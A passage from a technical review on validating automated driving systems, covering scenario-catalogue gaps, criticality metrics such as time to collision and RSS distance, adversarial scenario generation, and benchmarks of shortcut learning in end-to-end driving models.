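Suppose engineers have estimated every p in the catalogue perfectly, and every value is practically zero. The target is still one serious crash per 100 million kilometres. But the catalogue lacks one situation, say a sheet of ice sliding off a truck, which occurs once per 10 million kilometres. The ADS fails in 30% of these cases, and each failure causes a serious crash.

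10⁻⁷ per km × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁸ per km

That is three serious crashes per 100 million kilometres, three times the permitted rate, and no result on the listed types can lower it.

Coverage figures would not reveal the problem. If the episode lasts ten seconds and the car averages 100 km/h, the listed types can still account for 99.999997% of driving time. Road testing probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. A test fleet that drives a million kilometres has about a 10% chance of meeting the situation, and even over 10 million kilometres there is a 74% chance that the situation causes no crash.

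The missing risk may also be spread over many situations. A hundred types that each occur once per billion kilometres, with the same 30% failure rate, add up to the same three crashes. Finding one of them and repairing the software would remove only 1% of the problem. (How well fleet logs can reveal missing types is a separate question.)

The 30% is an assumption. An ADS that brakes for anything solid in its lane may cope with ice that nobody thought to test, and good results on many different obstacles are some reason to expect this. But that expectation is a judgment about how the system generalises, which tests on the listed types don't measure.

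Limiting the second sum directly requires road testing. At this target, the rule of three requires 300 million kilometres without a serious crash, which brings back the approval trap. Extreme value analysis can shorten the distance by extrapolating from near misses to crashes, but the estimate depends heavily on the metric used to score the near misses. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including scenario-based testing, and concluded that none could fully replace it.

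### Five premises

Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, list 16 conditions for which engineers need evidence before scenario tests can support a safety case. For a claim about the overall crash rate, the main requirements come down to five premises:

- The scenario types exhaust the ODD.
- The tests within each type represent the rest of that type.
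- Exposure is known and stable.
- The test environment is valid.
- The tests are new to the system.

Neurohr and colleagues ask for evidence that the set of scenario types is complete, or for reasons why it is safe to leave some out. Even a complete set can become incomplete before the vehicle goes on sale, as new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change or people start driving differently around automated cars. They conclude that developers have to keep monitoring the vehicles and updating the catalogue.

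**Exposure must be known and stable.** Exposure depends partly on the system, as with the extra cut-ins in front of a cautious ADS. Putze and colleagues give the example of a system that prefers motorway routes, so it drives behind trucks more often and is more exposed to ice falling from them. Exposure to a scenario can also be correlated with a triggering condition. Suppose 2% of all driving is in low sun, but 6% of cut-ins are, because both are common in the evening rush hour. Engineers who multiply the cut-in rate by 2% will underestimate the rate of cut-ins in low sun by a factor of three.

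Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, treat anything that requires braking as a hazard, so they don't need a long list of hazard types. They use recorded human driving to estimate how often hazards arise at intersections and between them, at high and low speed, and combine this with the chance that the ADS overlooks one. Few hazards are likely to fall outside such a broad category, but the data include only those that made people brake, so they omit risks specific to automation.

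Statistical uncertainty also accumulates. If engineers know an exposure and a failure probability with 95% confidence each, they can claim only 90% confidence in the product of the two under ISO 21448. A catalogue of 24 scenario types needs 48 such estimates, and each must reach about 99.9% confidence for the total risk to reach 95%. When a test series has no failures, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes only 2.3 times as many tests.

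**A valid test environment.** PEGASUS left open how to judge whether a simulation is accurate enough, and Neurohr and colleagues also call this an open research question. Rare failures require a very accurate simulation. A simulator that misses one crash per 100 million cut-ins is accurate by any ordinary standard, yet it would hide the entire risk in the earlier example.

If an ADS passes 3,000 cut-ins drawn at random, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such cut-ins. They can't say this if it first failed five of them and the developers repaired the software until it passed the same 3,000. They know that the repaired software handles those five cases, but they need a new random sample to estimate its overall failure rate. Zhao and colleagues make the same objection to fixed official test lists, since manufacturers can tune a vehicle to do well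 on them. A learned system can be tuned to the tests by accident if the test scenarios, or recordings much like them, end up in its training data.

### What happens between the tested points

Nearly every practical shortcut depends on the assumption that tests within a scenario type represent the rest of that type. This assumption often rests on what Neurohr and colleagues call smoothness, meaning that a slight change in the parameters changes the result only slightly. Engineers use smoothness to extend one result to nearby cases, and to search for dangerous cases by changing the parameters in whichever direction makes the outcome worse.

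Interpolating between tested scenarios is reasonable for a simple rule-based planner, since the braking it needs changes gradually with the gap and the closing speed. Its behaviour changes abruptly only at boundaries that its designers specified. For example, the Volvo-based model in Zhao and colleagues switches from cruise control to emergency braking when the time to collision falls below a speed-dependent threshold. An engineer can look up the threshold, test on both sides of it and interpolate everywhere else.

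Rule-based systems can break the smoothness assumption too. Suppose a planner brakes when a car cuts in at 15 metres or more and swerves when the gap is shorter, but braking actually needs 17 metres. The vehicle avoids a crash at 10 metres by swerving and at 20 metres by braking, but it crashes at 16 metres. An engineer who knows the rule will test near 15 metres and find the fault, but an outside assessor using a coarse grid of test distances may miss it. Real planners contain many such rules, and their boundaries can cross in unplanned ways. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, researchers have shown that smoothness does not hold in general, and a survey of the field found no method for assuring it.

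There is less reason to expect smoothness from learned systems. Neurohr and colleagues note that machine-learning algorithms can misclassify an image after a minor change to it, and conclude that engineers cannot easily assume smoothness where a vehicle relies on these algorithms for perception. This problem already applies to the camera software in a modular stack. In an end-to-end model, it applies to the whole path from image to steering, and testers have no written thresholds to help them find where behavior might change abruptly.

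Smoothness in the four cut-in parameters would not be enough anyway, because an end-to-end model may also respond to things they leave out. It could respond smoothly to the gap and still fail because of a shadow. (The evidence on how far end-to-end models do this belongs to a later section.)

The choice of what to vary therefore depends on the system. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set of 52 test scenarios of which only four were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with different objects that had no bearing on the ego vehicle's driving policy. This criticism is fair for a planner with explicit rules, where passing all 52 provides no more evidence than passing the four. But nobody can be sure beforehand that the extra objects won't affect how an end-to-end model drives, so some of the 48 might be worth running.

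If engineers draw fresh cut-ins at random from the real distribution, with realistic variation in light, paint, weather and background as well as in gap and speed, the failure rate they measure is a fair estimate even for a system whose behavior does not vary smoothly with the scenario. For such a system, though, they cannot rely on importance sampling or subset simulation to get the estimate faster, because both methods need a score that rises as scenarios become more dangerous. Without these methods, showing that an end-to-end model crashes in fewer than one in 100 million cut-ins would take about 300 million simulated cut-ins without a crash. At ten seconds each in real time, a thousand computers would need about five weeks. A large company could afford that, but it would have to repeat the work for every scenario type and every retrained version of the model. The simulator would also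 have to produce images that the model treats like those from a real camera.

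## How are critical scenarios chosen, and which failures do the metrics miss?

Importance sampling and subset simulation both need a criticality metric, a score for how close each cut-in came to a crash. Engineers also use these metrics to select episodes from recorded traffic and to guide searches for failures, so the choice of metric largely determines which situations an ADS faces in testing.

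### Scoring one gap in several ways

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the car 30 metres ahead drives at 20 m/s, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The table gives this situation's scores on the most common metrics. Most of the thresholds come from *Criticality Metrics*, an online catalogue in which Westhofen (2026) collected them from earlier studies and road rules.

| Metric | Formula | Value here | When engineers or regulators treat it as critical |
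|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision (TTC) | gap ÷ closing speed | 3 s | Below 1 to 3 s, depending on the study |
| Time headway | gap ÷ ego speed | 1 s | Germany recommends 1.8 s and fines drivers below 0.9 s |
| Required deceleration | closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) | 1.7 m/s² | Above 3.4 m/s² in one scheme; 6 m/s² counts as emergency braking |
| RSS safe distance | given below | 70 m needed, 30 m available | When the gap is shorter than the safe distance |
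| Post-encroachment time (PET) | time the second road user enters a shared area − time the first one leaves it | Not applicable | Below 1 to 1.5 s |

The same 30-metre gap is harmless by one metric and dangerous by another because the metrics make different assumptions. Time to collision (TTC) assumes that neither car changes speed. Required deceleration assumes that the ego vehicle brakes at once and that the car ahead keeps its speed. If the ego vehicle takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 20 metres and the required deceleration rises to 2.5 m/s².

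A gap of 60 metres closing at 20 m/s also gives a TTC of 3 seconds, but avoiding a collision takes twice the braking, 3.3 m/s². A crash would also be much worse. One formula in Westhofen's catalogue puts the probability of a death at about (Δv ÷ 31.74 m/s)⁴, where Δv is the change in a car's speed during the impact. If two equally heavy cars collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s, each changes speed by 5 m/s and the formula gives 0.06%. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, it gives about 1%, sixteen times as much.

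TTC also fails to detect tailgating. If the ego vehicle follows five metres behind another car and both drive at 30 m/s, the gap isn't closing, so the TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. Time headway does reveal the problem, because it is only 0.17 seconds.

So does the safe distance from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of driving rules proposed by Mobileye, a company owned by Intel. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) derives the distance from a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The safe distance is the difference between the distances the two cars travel:

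d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² ÷ (2 a_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 a_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a_acc is the rear car's highest acceleration while it responds, a_min is its guaranteed braking, and a_max is the front car's hardest braking. A negative result counts as zero. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and illustrative values of 2, 6 and 8 m/s² for a_acc, a_min and a_max, the rear car in the example covers 15.3 metres while it responds and 80.1 metres while it brakes. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 70 metres. If the guaranteed braking were only 4 m/s², the safe distance would be 110 metres. The paper leaves the actual values to discussion with regulators, and the choice affects how much of ordinary motorway driving counts as dangerous.

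Post-encroachment time (PET) works for paths that cross. If a car turning left clears the patch of road where its path crosses an oncoming car's, and the oncoming car reaches that patch 1.2 seconds later, the PET is 1.2 seconds. Engineers can calculate it only after the event.

### Which metric suits which situation

Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, reviewed 43 metrics and proposed a way to choose among them. They find time-to-collision (TTC) well suited to one car following another. At intersections it is often infinite, because it is finite only when both vehicles are predicted to be in the same place at the same moment. If a turning car would clear the point where the paths cross just 0.3 seconds before an oncoming car arrives, TTC is still infinite. A slight change in one car's heading can also make a predicted collision appear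 or vanish, so TTC jumps even though the danger has hardly changed.

One analysis assessed 43 metrics for a left turn across oncoming traffic. It first excluded metrics designed for pedestrians or car following, then those that need a predicted collision, including time-to-collision (TTC), and then several that could not distinguish a close call from a harmless pass. The remaining 14 included post-encroachment time (PET), required acceleration and three estimates of collision probability. Metrics can also be combined. For example, one combination counts required acceleration only if the two vehicles are likely to reach the crossing point at nearly the same time, which avoids false alarms from cars that pass that point many seconds apart.

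The choice of metric also depends on its purpose. A test car that decides during the drive which data to store should rarely miss a critical moment, even if that means many false alarms. Westhofen and colleagues suggest worst time to collision for this use. The metric considers every movement the two vehicles could physically make and takes the time until the earliest possible crash. It flags nearly all critical moments but also a great many harmless ones, so it would be a poor way to grade an ADS.

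### How well do the scores predict crashes?

Westhofen's catalogue cites little evidence on this point. In a 1978 study, PET correlated best with collision history among the metrics tested, but the correlation was not statistically significant. A 2015 study found a fairly close relationship between the number of collisions at various intersections and an index that combines PET with the energy a crash would release. For several other metrics, the catalogue states that no empirical analysis is available. Westhofen and colleagues say they relied on expert judgement for many of their ratings and call for studies to confirm or refute them.

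Much of the research behind these metrics also concerns human drivers. One of them, time to brake, is the time left until braking can no longer prevent a collision. When it reaches zero, a human driver will probably crash, because people seldom steer around an obstacle at the last moment. An automated driving system might do so routinely, in which case a value of zero would overstate the danger.

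*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues, in discussing human takeovers as a measure of safety, that the relation between near-accidents and accidents probably does not hold in rare, difficult cases. This seems right for an ADS, whose near misses and crashes can have different causes. A system that follows too closely will produce many low scores but may still always brake in time. A system may also keep generous distances, have no near misses, and then drive into an overturned lorry. The metrics are more reliable for finding situations worth testing than for forecasting how often a system will crash.

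### Filtering recordings and steering searches

To filter recordings, software calculates the metric for every moment of an episode, takes the worst value and keeps the episode if that value crosses a threshold. Critical episodes are rare, so even a good filter returns mostly harmless ones. Suppose a million episodes contain 100 critical ones, and the filter catches 95% of these and rejects 99% of the rest. It returns 95 critical episodes and about 10,000 others. A second metric or a person then has to separate them.

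In a search, the score shows whether the tests are getting closer to a failure. If the smallest TTC in a cut-in falls from 4 seconds to 2 when the gap shrinks, the software can try even smaller gaps. It couldn't do this if engineers recorded only whether the ADS crashed, because a thousand safe runs would all get the same result. Some searches generate new scenarios from the most dangerous earlier ones. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a simulated driver learns by trial and error to create dangerous situations and earns a reward for each success. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022), for example, includes the RSS distance in that reward.

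Engineers can sometimes calculate the hardest cases instead of searching for them. CCTest, a method described by Song and colleagues, uses braking distances and accelerations to calculate the most difficult conflict that a vehicle could still handle in theory. The practitioners they consulted valued this highly, because differences between systems are clearest near the limit. The practitioners were more sceptical of two reinforcement-learning methods that reward any violation of a requirement, such as speeding, since the resulting scenarios may be unrealistic.

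### Dynasto and the problem of unfair crashes

A simulated driver rewarded for every collision soon learns to swerve into the ego vehicle from half a metre away. No ADS could avoid such a crash, so the crash doesn't reveal a fault in the system being tested. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tried to keep only the crashes where the ego vehicle was at fault.

One method first uses reinforcement learning to train a simulated opponent that shares a two-lane motorway with the ego vehicle and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. The opponent earns a large bonus for a valid collision, meaning that it left a safe distance when it began to cut in or brake and did not run into the ego vehicle from behind. In a second step, the software replays the opponent's successful moves from different starting positions, lanes and speeds, while the ego vehicle reacts afresh each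 time. With the same number of test runs, the two steps together found 60% to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone.

The safe distance allows for the other car braking to a stop, so the rule is strict. At the speeds in the earlier example, 30 and 20 m/s, the safe distance is 61 metres. Dynasto would discard a crash that followed a cut-in at 30 metres, although the ego vehicle could have avoided it by braking at 1.7 m/s² if the other car had kept its speed. The rule makes it hard to blame the ego vehicle unfairly, but it discards some crashes that a careful driver would have prevented.

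Searches also tend to find the same failure again and again. Humeniuk and colleagues compared the relative positions and speeds in the last eight time steps before each collision and deleted near-copies, which left about 200 failures for each of the two systems they tested. They then turned each failure into a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, brakes in the same lane, collision", and measured the difference between two sequences by the number of events to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Grouping similar sequences reduced the 200 failures to about 12 patterns per system. In one pattern, the ego vehicle copies the other car's lane change too closely and hits it from the side. In another, it fails to brake when the car ahead slows down.

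Twelve patterns are far more useful to a developer than 200 videos, and they give a more accurate count of what is wrong. But both systems received exact positions and speeds in a simple two-dimensional simulator, so failures could differ only in movement. With a camera-based end-to-end model, two crashes might share the sequence "cut-in, braking, collision" although low sun caused one and late planning the other. The method would group them, and a developer who fixed the planning might consider the whole pattern solved. Rerunning every failure in the group after a fix, instead of one representative, would catch this mistake.

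### What the formulas leave out

Most of these metrics need a list of objects with positions and speeds. In fleet recordings, that list usually comes from the car's own perception software. If the software missed a motorcyclist, there is no gap to measure, and the near miss doesn't register. Filtering by TTC then discards episodes in which perception failed. Developers can relabel recordings later with slower and more accurate software, but that doesn't help if the car used the same filter to decide which recordings to store.

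The formulas also leave out appearance. A pedestrian ten metres away has the same TTC in a yellow jacket as in a grey coat against a grey wall, so ranking scenarios by TTC gives engineers no reason to test both. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that clothing colour matters, and that pedestrians who blend into the background can go partly or entirely undetected.

In recorded traffic, the criticality score partly reflects how well the recorded driver drove. Suppose a driver comes up on a slower car 100 metres ahead, closing at 10 m/s, and slows at 1 m/s². The TTC never falls below 10 seconds, so no common threshold would select the episode. A new model that detected the slower car only at five metres would have to brake at 10 m/s², about the limit on a dry road. The episode would be a good test for that model, but the filter misses it because the recorded driver slowed down early. If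 the recording comes from an earlier software version, the filter tends to select situations that were difficult for that version.

Any ranking by criticality puts calm scenes last, which is why the PEGASUS partners expected to find automation risks only by luck. For example, a network may brake for a shadow on an empty road, where there is no object to score. Longitudinal jerk, the rate at which a vehicle's acceleration changes, can help because it describes the ego vehicle's own movement and needs no object list. Westhofen rates it as useful for analysing recordings but not for live warnings, since it rises only once a driver has reacted. Engineers could feed calm recordings to a new model and use the jerk of its planned movements to flag every abrupt manoeuvre, whatever the traffic was doing.

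### Choosing scenes with the model under test

Comparing two versions of a model uses the same idea. Engineers feed both versions the same recording and keep the scenes in which one plans to brake and the other doesn't. This works on empty roads and requires no object list. Song and colleagues describe CoCoMagic, a search method that goes further by altering scenarios to maximize the difference in rule violations between two versions. The practitioners thought it would suit regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. However, a fault common to both versions causes no disagreement, so the comparison can miss it.

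When there is no earlier version, developers can use a model's uncertainty to choose scenes. They train several copies of the model from different random starting points and select scenes in which the copies' planned paths differ widely. Some models also score several candidate paths before choosing one, and nearly equal scores for very different paths indicate a close decision. But copies trained on the same recordings can all be wrong while showing little uncertainty when a scene contains something those recordings lack, such as a sheet of ice sliding off a truck.

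Engineers can search for a model's failures using a surrogate, a stand-in that needs less computation. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) built surrogates for two camera-based end-to-end models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. Searching with the real models would have required generating realistic video for every attempt, at about 1.4 hours of graphics-processor time per five-second clip. They estimated that doing this for 50 scenes would take roughly 4,300 processor-hours.

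1. They copied each model's planning head, the final part of the network that turns internal features into a path, and left its weights unchanged.
2. They trained a small network to produce those features directly from the true positions of vehicles and lanes, so that the surrogate needs no images.
3. They adjusted another car's steering and acceleration step by step to bring it into the path that the surrogate planned. To get a variety of attacks, they sorted them by timing and angle of approach.
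4. They worked out an escape route for each attack and discarded the 15% of attacks that had none.
5. They generated video only for the 50 remaining scenes per model.

The search took about 30 processor-hours per model, and the video took another 70. On ordinary recordings where a surrogate predicted a collision, the real model's planned path also led to a collision 60% of the time for SparseDrive and 67% for DiffusionDrive. Across all the ordinary recordings, the collision rates were 1.6% and 1.3% respectively, so the surrogates narrowed the search a great deal.

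The attacks against DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those against SparseDrive also included oncoming cars and cars braking in front. Seyam and colleagues then retrained the models' planning heads on these scenes and tested the models in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that reconstructs real recordings as realistic video. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2% after training on its own scenes, but only to 30.8% after training on SparseDrive's. Which scenarios are critical therefore depends partly on the model, so a fixed list of hard cases will test some manufacturers' systems more severely than others.

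The surrogates still take the true positions of road users as input, so they can find a cut-in that the planning head handles badly, but not a case where the cameras miss a pedestrian in a grey coat.

### Collisions after the threat was detected

Leaving out the cameras is reasonable only if perception failures rarely cause the crashes, so Seyam and colleagues checked whether the original models had detected the other vehicle before each collision in the NeuroNCAP tests. They counted a vehicle as detected if it appeared in the model's own output at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. The models had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions and 95.8% of SparseDrive's. When the required share was raised from 30% to 70%, DiffusionDrive's figure fell only moderately, from 97.8% to 89.3%.

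These percentages need a baseline, because DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in 93% of all tests, including those it passed. Even if detection made no difference to the outcome, about 93% of collisions would have come after it. The results by type of test are more informative:

| DiffusionDrive in NeuroNCAP | Detected, collided | Detected, avoided | Missed, collided | Missed, avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
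| Stationary vehicle | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Vehicle from the side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

In tests with oncoming vehicles, the model crashed 56% of the time when it detected the other vehicle and 79% of the time when it missed it. Detection helped, but misses were too rare to explain most of the crashes. In tests with vehicles coming from the side, the model detected every vehicle and hit half of them.

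When Seyam and colleagues froze the perception part and retrained only the planning head, collisions fell by about half. The features that the planning head receives must therefore have contained enough information about the other car to avoid many of these crashes, which detection alone doesn't show. The original models had not learned to use that information. Seyam and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which dangerous encounters hardly ever occur.

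In nearly all of these crashes, the other vehicle was on the model's own object list, so software could calculate geometric metrics such as TTC or required deceleration and flag the danger. Ordinary cut-ins and oncoming cars are therefore still useful tests for planning failures of this kind, and conventional metrics can detect these failures.

But the choice of scenarios favours that conclusion. Every NeuroNCAP scenario puts another vehicle on a collision course, so none could reveal a model braking for a shadow. They also include no hard-to-see pedestrians, such as someone in a grey coat. The 95.9% figure comes from two research models facing collisions in one simulator, so it can't establish what share of an end-to-end model's failures on the road would be planning failures.

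### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

SparseDrive collided with the attacking car in 32 (64%) of the 50 scenes generated against it. Its collision rate in NeuroNCAP was 28%, and on ordinary recordings its planned path led to a collision within three seconds in 1.6% of cases. These figures come from different kinds of test, but they differ so widely mainly because of how people or software chose the scenes. Converting any of them into crashes per kilometre would require knowing how often such scenes occur on the road.

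Importance sampling can correct for testing dangerous scenes more often than they occur in traffic, because engineers choose the test distribution and so know how to weight each crash. But in a search that builds new scenarios from earlier failures, or adjusts a car's steering until it hits something, each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. It is hard to calculate how likely the search was to reach a particular scene, so engineers have no weight to apply. Subset simulation avoids this problem because it tracks the probability at every stage.

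Comparing model versions by the number of failures found is equally risky. The scenes found by searching for the old version's weaknesses are specific to that version, so a repaired model may pass most of them even though a fresh search would find just as many new failures. A fair comparison requires a new search on each version, with equal effort.

A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. On ordinary recordings, the DiffusionDrive surrogate predicted only 54% of the collisions that the real model's planned paths led to, so a search that relies on it can miss many failures, even ones that depend only on positions and speeds.

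## Do scenario parameters capture what an end-to-end model responds to?

A concrete scenario fixes only its listed parameters. A cut-in at 15 metres with a speed difference of 40 km/h can involve a white van or a red hatchback, at noon or at dusk, beside a field or a row of shops. Engineers who run one of these variants and count the result for all of them rely on the hypothesis that the system succeeds about equally often in any two concrete scenarios that share all listed parameters. The hypothesis has to be about success rates because a simulator may not produce the same run twice.

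A rule-based planner that receives the same object list twice will respond the same way almost by definition. Whether an end-to-end model responds the same way to two scenes with the same scenario parameters depends on what the network learned from its training data. Researchers can test this by holding the traffic situation constant and changing something that the scenario catalogue doesn't list.

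### Cues that happened to work in training

Imitation learning trains a network only to match the recorded driver's path, so the network may learn to rely on any detail that always accompanies the right manoeuvre rather than on the reason for the manoeuvre. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Tests that contain the same detail don't reveal it.

A well-known example from around 2019 involves the car's own speed. In recordings, a car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped a moment later. A model that receives its own speed as an input can therefore learn that a stationary car stays stationary, and fail to set off when the light turns green. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) report that they left current speed out of their model's inputs because, when they tried including it, this kind of confusion still outweighed the benefits.

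The model, also called PlanT 2.0, is a learned planner for the CARLA simulator. It receives the true positions of vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles from the simulator rather than using cameras. It learned to drive by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based program with access to the same kind of data. Because the input is a list of objects, an experimenter can move or delete one object and see how the planned path changes.

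Gerstenecker and colleagues first placed roadworks in the model's own lane, and the model steered around them correctly. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, it still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they left the large warning sign in place but removed the cones behind it, the model drove straight at the sign. CARLA's roadworks all look much alike, so changing lanes in response to cones had worked throughout training.

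Another shortcut involved the ego vehicle's heading. PDM-Lite pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so in the training data, a car that has already started to turn always has a clear road. The experimenters put the ego vehicle behind an obstacle with traffic approaching and rotated the vehicle by hand. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. An engineer could add heading to a catalogue, but would hardly suspect that it determines whether the model waits for oncoming cars.

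### One hundred pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026), a benchmark by the same researchers, measures such effects in full simulated drives. It contains 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres per route, on one large CARLA map. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and surrounding traffic, but one is a standard CARLA route and the other contains one targeted change. The changes belong to 17 new scenario classes, including animals crossing instead of pedestrians, cars parked at odd angles, and a leading car that brakes without brake lights.

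Seven learned models drove the routes with three random seeds each. The last row of the table shows an extended version of PDM-Lite for comparison.

| Model | Input | Success on standard routes | Success on changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
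| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Extended PDM-Lite | True simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to each model's own starting point, or about 15 percentage points. Newer models do better on both kinds of route, but the gap hasn't closed. In a comparison in *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026), TFv6's success rate fell from 93.3% to 70.7% and BridgeDrive's from 95.0% to 75.0%, which are relative falls of 24% and 21%.

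The worst results came from fully blocked roads. In one class, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the vehicle has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. Gerstenecker and colleagues examined the four strongest models on this class. They used a score out of 100 that combines the success rate with CARLA's driving score (the share of the route completed, reduced for collisions and other infractions). PlanT 2.0 lost the most, 69.5% of its combined score. TransFuser++ lost the least, 26.7%, but still didn't stop reliably.

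In another class, a large wall stands across the road. On four of the five routes, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo, for example, adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph. But the photograph can't fully explain the failures, because a score of zero means that the models also failed on the fifth route, and because TransFuser++ has a lidar, which measures the distance to a solid surface whatever is printed on it.

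PlanT 2.0 shows even more clearly that appearance is only part of the problem. It receives a list of objects instead of images, so a photograph or unusual paint can't mislead it, yet it had the largest relative fall of the seven. It resembles the planner of a modular stack with perfect perception. An object list evidently doesn't protect a system from shortcuts if its planner learned from a narrow set of examples, so modular stacks with learned planners have this problem too.

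The scores on the blocked roads and walls look like stronger evidence against the hypothesis than they are. The partner routes contain no obstacle, so the two routes in each pair differ in at least one listed parameter. Any careful catalogue would list a blocked road as a separate scenario type. The results do show that the models had never learned to stop and wait.

Other pairs test the hypothesis more directly, because the manoeuvre stays the same and only the objects differ:

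- When the experimenters took the warning sign away from a construction site, the combined score of TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero, while SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 went from 100 to zero when they removed the cones instead.
- In CARLA, only emergency vehicles ignore the ego vehicle's right of way at junctions. When an ordinary car did the same, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions.
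- Snow or stickers on stop signs raised SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions from 6% to 33%. It still stopped, but too far from the line. The other three models were unaffected.

A catalogue entry for a car that takes the ego vehicle's right of way would list speeds, distances and angles. It probably wouldn't record whether the car was an ambulance, although this changed the outcome for two of the four models.

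### The same gap between different objects

Comparing two routes shows that behaviour changed, but not the parameter value at which it changes. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, November 2026) locates that value by varying one measured quantity in small steps. It tests six learned models and PDM-Lite on seven families of CARLA scenarios. At each step it records *commitment*, the share of runs in which the agent attempts to pass, and *competence*, the share of runs in which it passes without touching anything. It plots both measures against the varied quantity and defines a failure boundary as the point where a curve crosses 50%. Where commitment is higher than competence, the agent attempts some passes that it fails to complete without contact.

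In one scenario family, two parked cars narrow the road in 12 steps, from a gap of 3.64 metres to none. The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers count any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked. In another family, a vending machine on one side and street barriers on the other leave between 3.06 and 2.32 metres, so the vehicle can always get through. Every agent tested in this second family tried to drive through at every width. The table gives the gap at which each agent's behaviour crosses 50%.

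| Agent | Attempts to pass between parked cars | Passes cleanly between parked cars | Passes cleanly between machine and barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 2.69 m |
| TransFuser++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 2.69 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 2.85 m |
| BridgeDrive | At every width | 2.90 m | 2.77 m |
| SimLingo | At every width | 3.38 m | 2.44 m |
| PDM-Lite | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | Not tested |

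TFv6 stopped attempting the gap at almost exactly the width where it could no longer pass cleanly, and it stopped in all 12 runs with a blocked road. BridgeDrive and SimLingo never stopped, even when the parked cars touched each other, and BridgeDrive pushed one of the cars as far as 55 metres.

SimLingo needs almost a metre more free width between parked cars than between the machine and the barriers. Of the learned models in the table, it is the worst with parked cars and the best with the machine and barriers. HiP-AD needs more width between the machine and the barriers than between parked cars. For TFv6, the difference is smaller than the statistical uncertainty. A catalogue with "free width" as its parameter would give a different limit and a different ranking of the models for each set of objects. Some of the difference may be due to geometry, since the objects are arranged differently.

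Bulat and colleagues also built a family called the identity ladder, in which only the object changes. They placed 14 roadside objects, one at a time, so that each extended half a metre into the lane and left about 8 metres free. The objects ranged from a traffic cone and a cardboard box to a trampoline and a playground slide. Each agent passed each object three times, for 42 runs per agent. They did not include PlanT 2.0 in these runs.

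PDM-Lite, TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD passed cleanly in all 42 runs. BridgeDrive passed cleanly in 40, and in the other two it waited so long at the vending machine that the time limit ran out before it passed. TFv6 passed cleanly in 38. It did not drive past the vending machine or a plastic chair in two of the three runs with each, but passed the other twelve objects cleanly every time.

This appears to favour the hypothesis, since 246 of the 252 runs went the same way whatever the object was. But the test was easy, because with 8 metres free an agent could respond quite differently to a chair and a mailbox and still pass both. TFv6's four refusals look like more than chance. They involved only two objects, which would happen about 1% of the time if the refusals fell at random among its 42 runs. Bulat and colleagues say that confirming the effect would take more runs per object. The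 14 objects also differ in size and shape, so their geometry is the same only in the two quantities that the researchers measured.

A scenario family with a vending machine and two waste bins at the roadside gives a clearer sign that TFv6 responds to something other than the measured parameter. The model did not pass the objects in 20 of 36 runs, including runs of the mildest variants, in which nothing extended into its lane. It passed cleanly every time only at the deepest intrusion, 1.09 metres. Engineers who assumed that a larger intrusion is always harder would have started testing with the variant that TFv6 handled best.

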